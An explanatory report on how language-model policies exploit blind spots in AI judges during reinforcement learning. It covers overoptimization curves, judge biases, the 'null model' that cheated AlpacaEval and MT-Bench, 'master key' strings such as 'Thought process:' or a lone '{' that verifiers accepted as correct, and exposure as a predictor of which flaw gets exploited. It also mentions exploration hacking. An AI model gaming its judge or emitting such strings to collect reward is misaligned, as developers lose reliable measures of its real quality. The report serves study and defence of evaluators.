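# Exploration against an AI judge and the exploitation of evaluator blind spots

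## How a policy is trained to please an AI judge

An AI judge is a machine-learning model that scores another model's output. Developers use such judges to train large language models. The language model answers a question, the judge grades the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce highly graded answers more often. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, the model being trained is called the policy and the grade is called the reward.

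Judges make mistakes, and the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts is its false-positive rate. Often the errors cluster, so that the judge reliably accepts or overrates one kind of bad answer. This is called a blind spot, and a policy can raise its reward by producing more answers of that kind. A policy is hacking the judge when its score rises because of the judge's errors, without a matching gain in real quality. To detect this, researchers need a gold standard, which is a measure of quality not used in training, such as an answer key, human raters or a much stronger model.

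A blind spot can do harm only if the policy writes an answer that falls into it. Whether that happens depends largely on exploration, the process by which a policy tries answers it does not yet favour.

### The training loop

In each training step, the policy generates one or more answers to each prompt in a batch. It builds each answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers. The judge gives each answer either a numerical score or a pass/fail grade. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make well-scored answers more probable and badly scored ones less probable. The next step starts with the updated policy, which generates somewhat different answers.

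*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reduces the update to a product of two factors: the direction in which the weights must move to make an answer more likely, and a number for how good the answer was. The policy receives only that number from the judge. If a wrong answer scores well because it sounds confident, the update makes both the answer and its confident tone more likely. Because the policy trains on its own answers, a habit that earns reward in one step turns up more often in the next, where it can earn reward again.

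### Kinds of judge

The oldest kind of judge for language models is the reward model. Its developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and train a model to give the preferred answer the higher score. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The trained reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

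A prompted language model can do the same job without special training. The developer gives it grading instructions, the question and one or more answers, and it returns a verdict. Some developers train a language model specifically to check answers, which is called a trained verifier. Any of these judges may use a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. A reference-based judge is given the correct answer and mostly compares the candidate answer with it, while a reference-free judge has to evaluate the candidate using only the question.

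Developers often prefer to check answers with a simple program where one will work, for example by comparing a number with an answer key or running code against tests. But these programs can reject correct answers that are written in an unexpected form. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, cites results in which rule-based checkers were almost never wrong when they accepted a mathematics answer, but recognised only 86 to 93 percent of the correct ones. On general science questions, they recognised only 35 to 58 percent. Developers also can't write such rules for essays, medical advice or summaries. Human graders could do the checking instead, but they are expensive. Lambert puts one human preference judgement at about a dollar or more in 2026, and one from a frontier AI model at less than a cent.

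Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data is the reverse. Low noise and high bias make judge hacking easier, because a policy can learn to exploit a consistent bias, such as the well-known bias of AI judges toward long answers or their own prose, but not a rater's random errors. Model-based verifiers also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, on the competition problems of the MATH-500 test set, a rule-based checker produced 10.4 percent false negatives and no false positives, while a language model checker produced 16.2 percent false negatives and 33.6 percent false positives.

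### Three ways to optimize against a judge

The simplest method, best-of-n selection, does not change the policy's weights. The policy writes n answers, the judge scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose that one answer in a thousand has a feature that the judge greatly overrates. A set of 16 answers contains at least one of these about 1.6 percent of the time, and a set of 1,000 contains one 63 percent of the time. One such answer is enough to exploit the judge's error, because the system returns whichever answer scores highest. Since the weights stay the same, the policy is no more likely to produce such an answer in the next search.

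Direct preference optimization (DPO) changes the policy's weights. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it to avoid a separate reward model and full reinforcement learning. The developer samples pairs of answers from a starting model, obtains a verdict on which is better, and trains the policy to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round count for more. Rafailov and colleagues used human preferences, but an AI judge can supply the verdicts instead. In this basic form, the policy writes no new answers during training, so exploration ends once the developer has collected the pairs. A blind spot in the judge can enter the data only if one of those pairs touches it. Exploration resumes if the developer samples new pairs from the updated policy and repeats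 the procedure.

Most of the recent experiments on judge hacking use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of an earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains an additional model to estimate how much reward to expect, and credits an answer for beating the estimate. GRPO drops that model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the yardstick. If the rewards in a group of G answers are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

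A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token in the answer receives this same advantage. A positive value makes the answer more likely and a negative value makes it less likely, and a clipping rule limits how far a single update can go.

If the judge accepts two of eight answers to a mathematics problem (reward 1) and rejects six (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected answer −0.58. If one of the accepted answers is correct and the other is a bluff that the judge failed to catch, both get +1.73, and training pushes the policy equally toward solving the problem and toward bluffing. On a harder problem, all eight answers may be wrong and the judge may accept only a bluff. The mean is then 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the bluff's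 advantage is +2.65. GRPO gives a lone success the largest advantage, which Lambert considers potentially valuable when a single answer out of many has solved a hard problem. With a faulty judge, this also gives a false positive the most weight on problems where the policy can't earn reward with a correct answer.

If the judge gives all eight answers the same mark, every advantage is zero and the reward from that group does not change the policy. A flaw in the judge therefore has no effect on training, however large it is, if the policy never produces an answer that triggers it.

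Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. They also distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Errors are random if the verifier's chance of accepting a wrong answer, or of rejecting a correct one, doesn't depend on what the answer looks like. Random errors raise the average reward of wrong answers, but subtracting the group mean cancels that increase and leaves a weaker version of the true signal. Before the division by the standard deviation, the signal is multiplied by one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. For the language-model verifier, with rates of 33.6 and 16.2 percent, this factor is about 0.5, so the policy learns at half strength but in the right direction. Systematic errors depend on some property of the answer, such as its format or opening phrase, and the policy can learn to produce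 that property. The harm from a 33.6 percent false-positive rate could therefore be minor or severe, depending on how the errors are distributed.

### The penalty for drifting away

Developers usually add a brake. They keep a frozen copy of the policy as it was before training, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL: sample answers from the current policy, take the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is now than under the reference model, and average. KL is zero when the two models behave identically and grows when the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model would rarely give. The training objective becomes

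expected reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

with β setting the strength of the brake. PPO-style training usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO places it directly in the loss. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having it. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

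The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use to derive DPO. The ideal policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If β is 0.1 and the judge gives one point to answers that use a certain trick and zero to all others, the multiplier for answers with the trick is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A trick that the reference model uses once in a million answers then appears in roughly 2 percent of them. With β at 0.05, it appears in nearly all of them. So a penalty of ordinary size may or may not keep a rare trick rare, and the outcome is very sensitive to β.

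That calculation describes the optimum, which a real training run may never reach. A run that samples 4,000 answers per step would sample a one-in-a-million trick about once every 250 steps. How soon the policy finds the trick depends on how it explores. In passive exploration, which all three methods above use, the policy tries whatever random sampling produces. In active exploration, the developer adds a bonus to the reward for answers that are untried or whose value is uncertain, so that training pushes the policy toward them. Both differ from "exploration hacking", which *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines as a model strategically altering its own exploration to influence the result of its training.

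### The overoptimization curves of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, is the classic measurement of what happens when a policy is optimized too hard against an imperfect judge. The experiment needed a great many labels, and human labels are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model was the gold standard, meaning that its scores defined which answers were better. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or by PPO, and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold score.

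The proxy's score went on rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and fell. With d as the square root of the KL between the starting policy and the optimized one, Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the gold score R, counted from the starting policy's level:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α is the rate of early improvement and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the optimized policy is no better than the original. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues note that this second formula probably fails very close to the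 start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so optimization could go further before quality fell. More labelled data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the proxy than one with 1.2 billion, having started out better, but unexpectedly its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This suggests that a more capable policy is no more prone to exploiting the proxy, though two sizes are weak evidence of a trend. The KL penalty also had, unexpectedly, no advantage over stopping early, since the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy was the same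 with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for lucky noise. The gold score would then rise less than the proxy's score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues prove this for normally distributed noise and infer that the observed fall must have another source. They attribute most of it to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, where a pattern such as "longer is better" no longer holds. The fall in the gold score, more than the gap between the two scores, therefore indicates that optimization has reached something like a blind spot.

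The curves are limited evidence about blind spots. They average over many prompts and do not identify the kinds of answer behind the fall. The gold standard is itself a reward model, so the curves cannot reveal errors it shares with the proxy. The policies were GPT-3-generation models, which Gao and colleagues considered too weak to actively manipulate a proxy. They expected that the curves might not hold for models that could.

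Later work has kept the design of optimizing a policy against one judge and evaluating it with a separate gold standard, but has changed the training method or the judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 win rates instead of a gold reward model. It found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, even though they train no explicit proxy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) replaced both reward models with language-model judges. In its experiments with 1.7-billion-parameter training judges, every policy eventually reached a very high training reward, while scores from the much larger gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, fell. The decline was steepest for policies trained against judges that do not reason before scoring.

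Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much the amount of training data for the proxy matters, which the 2022 study had left unclear. They used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and increased the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The best attainable gold score grew with the square root of log M, which rises by only about 40 percent over this 500-fold increase in data. For the smallest proxy, growth with log M itself fit about as well, but growth as fast as √M clearly did not fit. Their theory implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow also grows only with log M. They tested best-of-n and an idealized, sampled version of KL-penalized training but did not run reinforcement learning, so the result concerns how much improvement a given judge can support and does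 not show how a policy behaves during training.

### Three claims in one question

The overoptimization curves make it plausible that exploration systematically finds a judge's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that a rare error may do great damage if the policy can discover it and repeat it at will, while a frequent error may do little. But "systematically" can mean several things, and an experiment that supports one meaning may provide no evidence about the others.

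1. *A flaw that exists gets found.* To test this, researchers need a judge with a known flaw, natural or planted, and a training run long enough to give the policy a fair chance. A flaw that stays unused through such a run counts against the claim. Sampling alone suggests that the claim cannot hold without limit, since a policy that never produces the relevant kind of answer receives no reward for it.

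2. *Which flaw is found can be predicted.* Most judges have many flaws, and a policy may settle on one and ignore the rest. The obvious candidates for a predictor are the judge's false-positive rate on each kind of bad answer and the policy's propensity, meaning how often it produces that kind of answer before training against the judge begins. Both are measurable in advance. The prediction could succeed even if many flaws go unfound, and it could fail even if every flaw is found sooner or later.

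3. *More exploration finds more.* More samples per prompt, longer training or a bonus for novelty should then turn up additional flaws, or the same flaws earlier. Best-of-n in the 2022 study fits this description, since beyond the peak each further increase in n lowered the gold score. Yet wider exploration also turns up more good answers, and if the judge ranks those higher still, the policy may have less reason to exploit an error. A rise in the judge's score cannot settle which of the two has happened, so a test of this claim needs the gold standard at every level of exploration.

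## Fixed texts that fool judges

Researchers can find some of a judge's blind spots without training a policy against it. They give the judge answers with a known defect and count how often it accepts or prefers them. The defect may be slight, such as padding, or total, as when they submit the same meaningless text in reply to every question.

### The known biases

Most later work still measures the biases described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the judge's prompt. To test for it, the 2023 study had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare the two similar answers. All three showed strong position bias, mostly toward the answer shown first. The study also tested for verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers that are no better. It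 tested for self-preference, a judge's bias toward its own answers, but had too little data to reach a conclusion.

Later catalogues list more biases. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) adds deference to cited authorities and to majority opinion, among others. *BiasScope* (2026), which automates the search for such biases, includes stock phrases like "studies show" under deference to authority. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for a confident tone even when the content is wrong. Formatting also sways judges, and some benchmarks now correct their scores for it.

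Some of these biases are more useful to a policy than others. A policy controls the length, tone and formatting of its answers, so it can learn to exploit a judge's biases about any of them. It usually can't control whether its answer comes first or second. If the developer randomizes the order, position bias mostly adds noise to the reward.

Newer judges still have position bias, though the amount varies widely. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They showed each judge pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, meaning one slot won about 69 percent of the Qwen model's comparisons. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, worse than most of the older models. The two most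 biased judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also highly consistent when they repeated a comparison, so repeating a judgement doesn't expose the bias.

Recent studies disagree about how much length affects judges' verdicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no effect, with the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict below 0.011 for every judge. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian and found a correlation of about 0.25. The longer summary won 74 percent of the decided comparisons, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer. When the researchers held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57 percent. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b as judges, so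 the choice of judges can't be the whole explanation. The task probably matters too, since a slightly longer summary can hold more of the article, and preferring it for that reason is not entirely a mistake.

Zarei and colleagues also found that position bias depends on the layout of the prompt. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed between 24 and 53 percent of verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout. The judges usually favoured the slot next to the article, and three of the four switched to favouring the other slot when the researchers moved the article from the end of the prompt to the beginning.

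The evidence on self-preference is mixed too. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that handle both images and text tended to score their own outputs higher. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b, the one model that both wrote and judged summaries in their experiment. A developer therefore can't rely on a general list of biases to identify a particular judge's weaknesses. *Judging the Judges* (2026) similarly found that length bias varies between model families, so a correction tuned for one provider may fail on another.

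### One answer to every prompt

Biases of this kind tip close comparisons, but Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested whether a judge could be made to prefer an answer with no merit at all. They built a "null model", a program that ignores its input and always returns the same text, and entered it in three popular benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions, and its judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4. Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 prompts, and its judge compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and its judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. All three used GPT-4-1106-preview, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, as the judge.

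The researchers first tried self-praising texts, such as assurances that the response met every criterion, but these had win rates below 1 percent on AlpacaEval. They succeeded with a text that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, so that the judge failed to identify the answers it was supposed to compare. Position bias then helped the null model win, and the researchers designed the text to win from either slot.

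Zheng and colleagues improved this text further with a random search, which altered a string of characters placed in front of it and kept the changes that made the judge more likely to choose the null model. They assumed a cheater would not have the benchmark's questions, so they ran the search on a handful of public instructions. The resulting text still worked on the benchmark's questions.

| Benchmark | Hand-written text | After random search | Best verified model, October 2024 |
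|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Human graders would presumably have given the null model a win rate of zero. AlpacaEval's length correction, introduced to make the benchmark harder to game, raised the model's win rate from 76.9 to 86.5 percent because its text was short.

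Two obvious defences gave little protection. One was to keep the judge's prompt secret and publish only paraphrases of it. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, a text optimized on paraphrased prompts still won 92.1 percent of comparisons under the official prompt. The other was to filter out answers to which a small language model assigns low probability. The researchers set the threshold just high enough to let through all of GPT-4's answers, and the hand-written text also passed.

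The hand-written text won only 2.9 percent of comparisons against a Llama-3 judge with 8 billion parameters, and 0.4 percent against one with 70 billion. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models were worse at following instructions, and so less easily misled by false ones. But a longer random search raised the win rates to 95.4 and 95.1 percent. So a judge that resists a hand-written text may still be fooled by one found through trial and error, if the search can query the judge thousands of times.

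The benchmarks changed little in response. In *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval*, one of the researchers, posting as xszheng2020 (2024), asked AlpacaEval's maintainers to put the null model on the leaderboard. A maintainer replied that such an entry would normally be refused but had some value as a warning, and accepted it on 23 October 2024 with the label "(adversarial)". AlpacaEval kept its judge. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for reproducing judge-based evaluations, still lists the same GPT-4 version as the original default. The benchmark's documentation, tatsu-lab's *AlpacaEval*, warns against using it in place of human evaluation for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model.

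Arena-Hard changed more. Version 2.0 has new prompts, stronger models to compare against and a newer judge, either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5, and it corrects for length and markdown formatting. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) notes that Arena-Hard has every pair judged in both orders. These measures address the ordinary biases but don't directly address a text that confuses the judge about its own prompt. They also don't establish whether the newer judges would misread the null model's text.

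### Accepted as correct without an answer

The null model exploited judges that compare two open-ended answers. A judge that holds the correct answer has an easier job, but Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that even this kind of judge can accept a response that contains no answer at all. The team discovered this by accident when a training run collapsed.

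The policy in that run was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and output yes or no. The researchers trained the policy on 30,000 questions with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01). During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. The researchers then tested the trained policy on 5,000 new questions. It answered 94 percent of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3 percent with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90 percent of these empty responses correct.

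Zhao and colleagues then tested how widespread the flaw was. They collected ten such texts, which they call "master keys": a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six reasoning openers, which are phrases that announce a solution without giving one. They submitted each text as the response to every question in five test sets. GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (high-school problems) and AIME (competition problems) cover mathematics, while Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover general subjects. None of the texts contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive.

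| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Text and test set with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | blank space, AIME |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K; "Solution", AIME |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
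| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | blank space, NaturalReasoning |

Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are trained verifiers. The others are general-purpose models prompted to act as judges and to answer no if a solution was unclear or incomplete. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't carry over to current judges. A later section covers an audit of seven judges from 2026.

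Average acceptance rates hide large differences between texts. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87 percent of the AIME problems but a full stop on none of them. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed that judges accept such texts. On normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88 against 0.90. Those answers came from a model that was trying to solve the problems, and such a model rarely submits only a blank space.

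Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models accept empty responses, even when given the correct answer, because they solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. They had sometimes seen Claude Sonnet 4 do this. As a partial test, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on MATH. On NaturalReasoning it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent, so the explanation fits the math benchmarks much better than the general questions. Removing the question is also risky for general questions, because a judge may need it to tell whether two differently worded answers are equivalent.

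Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not reliably help. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate on Multi-subject RLVR from 51.4 to 5.3 percent, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's on GSM8K from 12.8 to 87.6 percent. Banning a list of phrases would not have been enough, because GPT-4o also accepted several close variants of the openers, including one that it accepted on half of the GSM8K questions.

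Retraining was the most effective remedy. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 new examples to the 160,000 graded ones used to train Multi-sub RM. For each new example, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only the first sentence, which typically just restates what the problem asks for, and labelled it incorrect. They checked that none of the ten test phrases appeared in the new examples, then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, which they call Master-RMs. The 7-billion-parameter version had an average false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and a worst rate of 2.9 percent. It agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did, so it was not simply rejecting answers indiscriminately.

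The truncated answers account for only part of the improvement. Qwen2.5-7B had an average rate of 12.6 percent before this training, and Multi-sub RM, the same model trained on only the original 160,000 examples, already had a rate of 1.1 percent. Adding the truncated answers mainly removed the remaining weak spots, such as the 11.5 percent rate on blank spaces. These results don't show how a Master-RM would perform as the judge in a training run, where the policy can try other kinds of empty answer. Zhao and colleagues say that phrases suggesting reflection or self-checking at the end of a solution still need study.

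### Acceptance and production

Probes like these measure what a judge accepts, not how often a policy would write it. The null model is an extreme case. Its text imitates a judge's prompt, and the optimized version begins with a long string of gibberish. A language model answering ordinary questions would almost never sample that text. The search could reach it because it started from a text that people had written to fool the judge and could try any characters.

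Many models begin their solutions with an empty opener, so a policy can produce a master key by stopping early. That may be why the collapsed policy settled on openers. Zhao and colleagues list the responses that make up 99 percent of its output, and all of them are openers. None is a bare punctuation mark, although on GSM8K the same judge accepted a colon about as often as "Thought process:" (90.8 and 90.9 percent). The policy trained on other questions, where the rates may have differed, and the researchers did not measure how often it used each text beforehand. Still, false-positive rates alone would have been a poor predictor of which flaw the policy would exploit.

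A policy can also go through a whole training run without exploiting a flaw in its judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known bias in the judge in each of eight settings, and in two of them the policy never exploited it. They suspect the behaviour the bias rewarded was too rare in those settings for the policy to discover in time.

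A judge that resists a fixed set of probes may still be exploitable. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the null model won only 0.4 percent of the time, until a search tailored to that judge found a text that won 95 percent of the time. A policy in training also adapts to its judge, though it searches among the answers it is likely to write.

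## Which flaw does training find first?

Some judges accept many kinds of nonsense in static tests but still train a policy successfully, while some more accurate judges fail. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy against two versions of the same small model as the judge, and the policy exploited the version that had done better on ordinary accuracy tests. Later work explains much of the difference by combining how often the judge accepts each kind of bad answer with how often the policy writes it.

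### An accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier to recover the correct answers that rule-based checkers miss. A program first compares the policy's final answer with the reference. If the program accepts the answer, the policy earns the reward; otherwise, a language model checks the answer again. The language model can accept a correct answer in an unusual format, or mistakenly accept a wrong one, but it cannot reverse the program's acceptance.

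The researchers trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers. For the second opinion, they first used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general-purpose reasoning model. They then fine-tuned it to check answers, using about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. When tested on answers that the program had rejected, the fine-tuned model recognised 62 percent of the correct ones, up from 49 percent. Of the answers it accepted, 73 percent were correct, up from 68 percent.

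The policy averaged 55.0 percent on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the program alone, 57.3 percent when the original model was added, and only 55.6 percent when the fine-tuned version was added instead. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, and the run with the fine-tuned judge later collapsed. After about 450 steps, its training reward surged while the reward from GPT-4o, which served as the gold standard, fell steeply. The same judge failed on two other training sets. On one of them, WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance, the two rewards diverged after about 200 steps. The policy finished at 35.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, down from 36.4 percent before training.

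Most of the exploits were either a single character, such as "{", or a long string of gibberish. In one case, the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy submitted only "{". The judge misread this as the set {0.3}, treated a one-number set as equivalent to the number itself, and accepted the answer.

Huang and colleagues then tested both versions with 13 kinds of empty or manipulative answer on 471 problems. The fine-tuned judge accepted 18.8 percent of them and the original 12.3 percent. Of the two kinds that the policy had used, the fine-tuned judge accepted more isolated symbols (29.5 against 23.6 percent) but less gibberish (10.6 against 20.8 percent). The researchers suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge's flaws. But the same starting policy learned to use "{" and gibberish against the fine-tuned version, so weakness can't be the whole explanation.

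Part of the explanation is that averages over a kind of answer hide large differences between individual strings. When Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested the brace by itself in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the fine-tuned judge accepted it on 63 percent of problems and the original judge on only 13 percent.

### Verifiers that skip the reasoning

Both of these judges are generative verifiers, which write out some reasoning before giving a verdict. Huang and colleagues also tested xVerify, a family of trained verifiers that they call discriminative because it outputs the verdict directly. The version with 0.5 billion parameters accepted 0.1 percent of the manipulative answers, and the version with 3 billion accepted 0.4 percent. General-Verifier, a generative verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, accepted 7.7 percent.

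The larger xVerify also held up in training. In a run of 550 steps, its reward never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004, and the policy had its best score on the AIME 2024 competition problems at the end. The judge also recognised 78 percent of the correct answers that the program had missed, more than the fine-tuned generative judge did, so it was not simply strict. A strict judge can reject many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

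Huang and colleagues give two reasons why discriminative verifiers might be safer. A misleading answer can derail written reasoning, as the brace did, and discriminative verifiers don't write any. Training on a simple choice between correct and incorrect may also teach a model to ignore superficial features of the text. Huang and colleagues can't separate these effects from differences in training data, because they didn't train the same model in both styles. Skipping the reasoning isn't enough to make a judge safe, since the 72-billion-parameter judge that accepted "Thought process:" also answered with only a yes or no.

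### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues start from the fact that GRPO can reinforce a pattern only when the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They call the product of these two rates the pattern's exposure. Multiplied by the number of answers per training step, it gives the number of rewards the pattern should earn per step at the start of training:

exposure = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

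In one of their runs, the policy wrote 256 answers per step and claimed in 2.13 percent of them that its "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. The judge accepted that text on 61 percent of problems, so the exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3 rewards per step. A second pattern, which asserted that the answer followed from unnamed theorems, had a false-positive rate of 90 percent but a propensity of only 0.59 percent, for an exposure of about 1.4. The policy exploited the first pattern, although an audit of the judge alone would have picked out the second.

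To test the idea more widely, Lyu and colleagues used 14 patterns, the 13 kinds from Huang and colleagues plus reasoning openers. They represented each pattern with one string, such as "{", "True" or a fake system notice, and measured how often each of seven judges accepted it. The main study used four judges: Huang's original and fine-tuned models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and the small xVerify. They held back the other three (General-Verifier, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) to see whether the results carried over.

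The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, hardly ever writes such strings, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with the strings. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples. The researchers rotated these percentages among three groups of patterns to produce three starting policies, so each pattern had a different percentage in each policy. This removed any natural link between what the policy tends to write and what a judge tends to accept.

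They then sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy on each set of problems to measure its propensities, recorded the exposures, and trained with GRPO for 300 steps. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. A rule-based answer checker, hidden from the policy, served as the gold standard. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the share of the policy's output made up of wrong answers of that kind accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks, ten steps apart.

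Of the 36 main runs, 24 combined the four core judges with the three starting policies and two problem sets, one hard and one easy. Nine used the held-back judges on the hard problems, and three were controls without planted strings. The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs.

| Predictor | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern highest | AUROC in the 24 core runs |
|---|---|---|
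| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's ordinary accuracy | not applicable | 0.379 |

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Predicting that less accurate judges would be more exploitable did worse than guessing. The false-positive rate was a good guide to whether a policy would exploit a pattern at all, but exposure was much better at identifying which pattern it would exploit first. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

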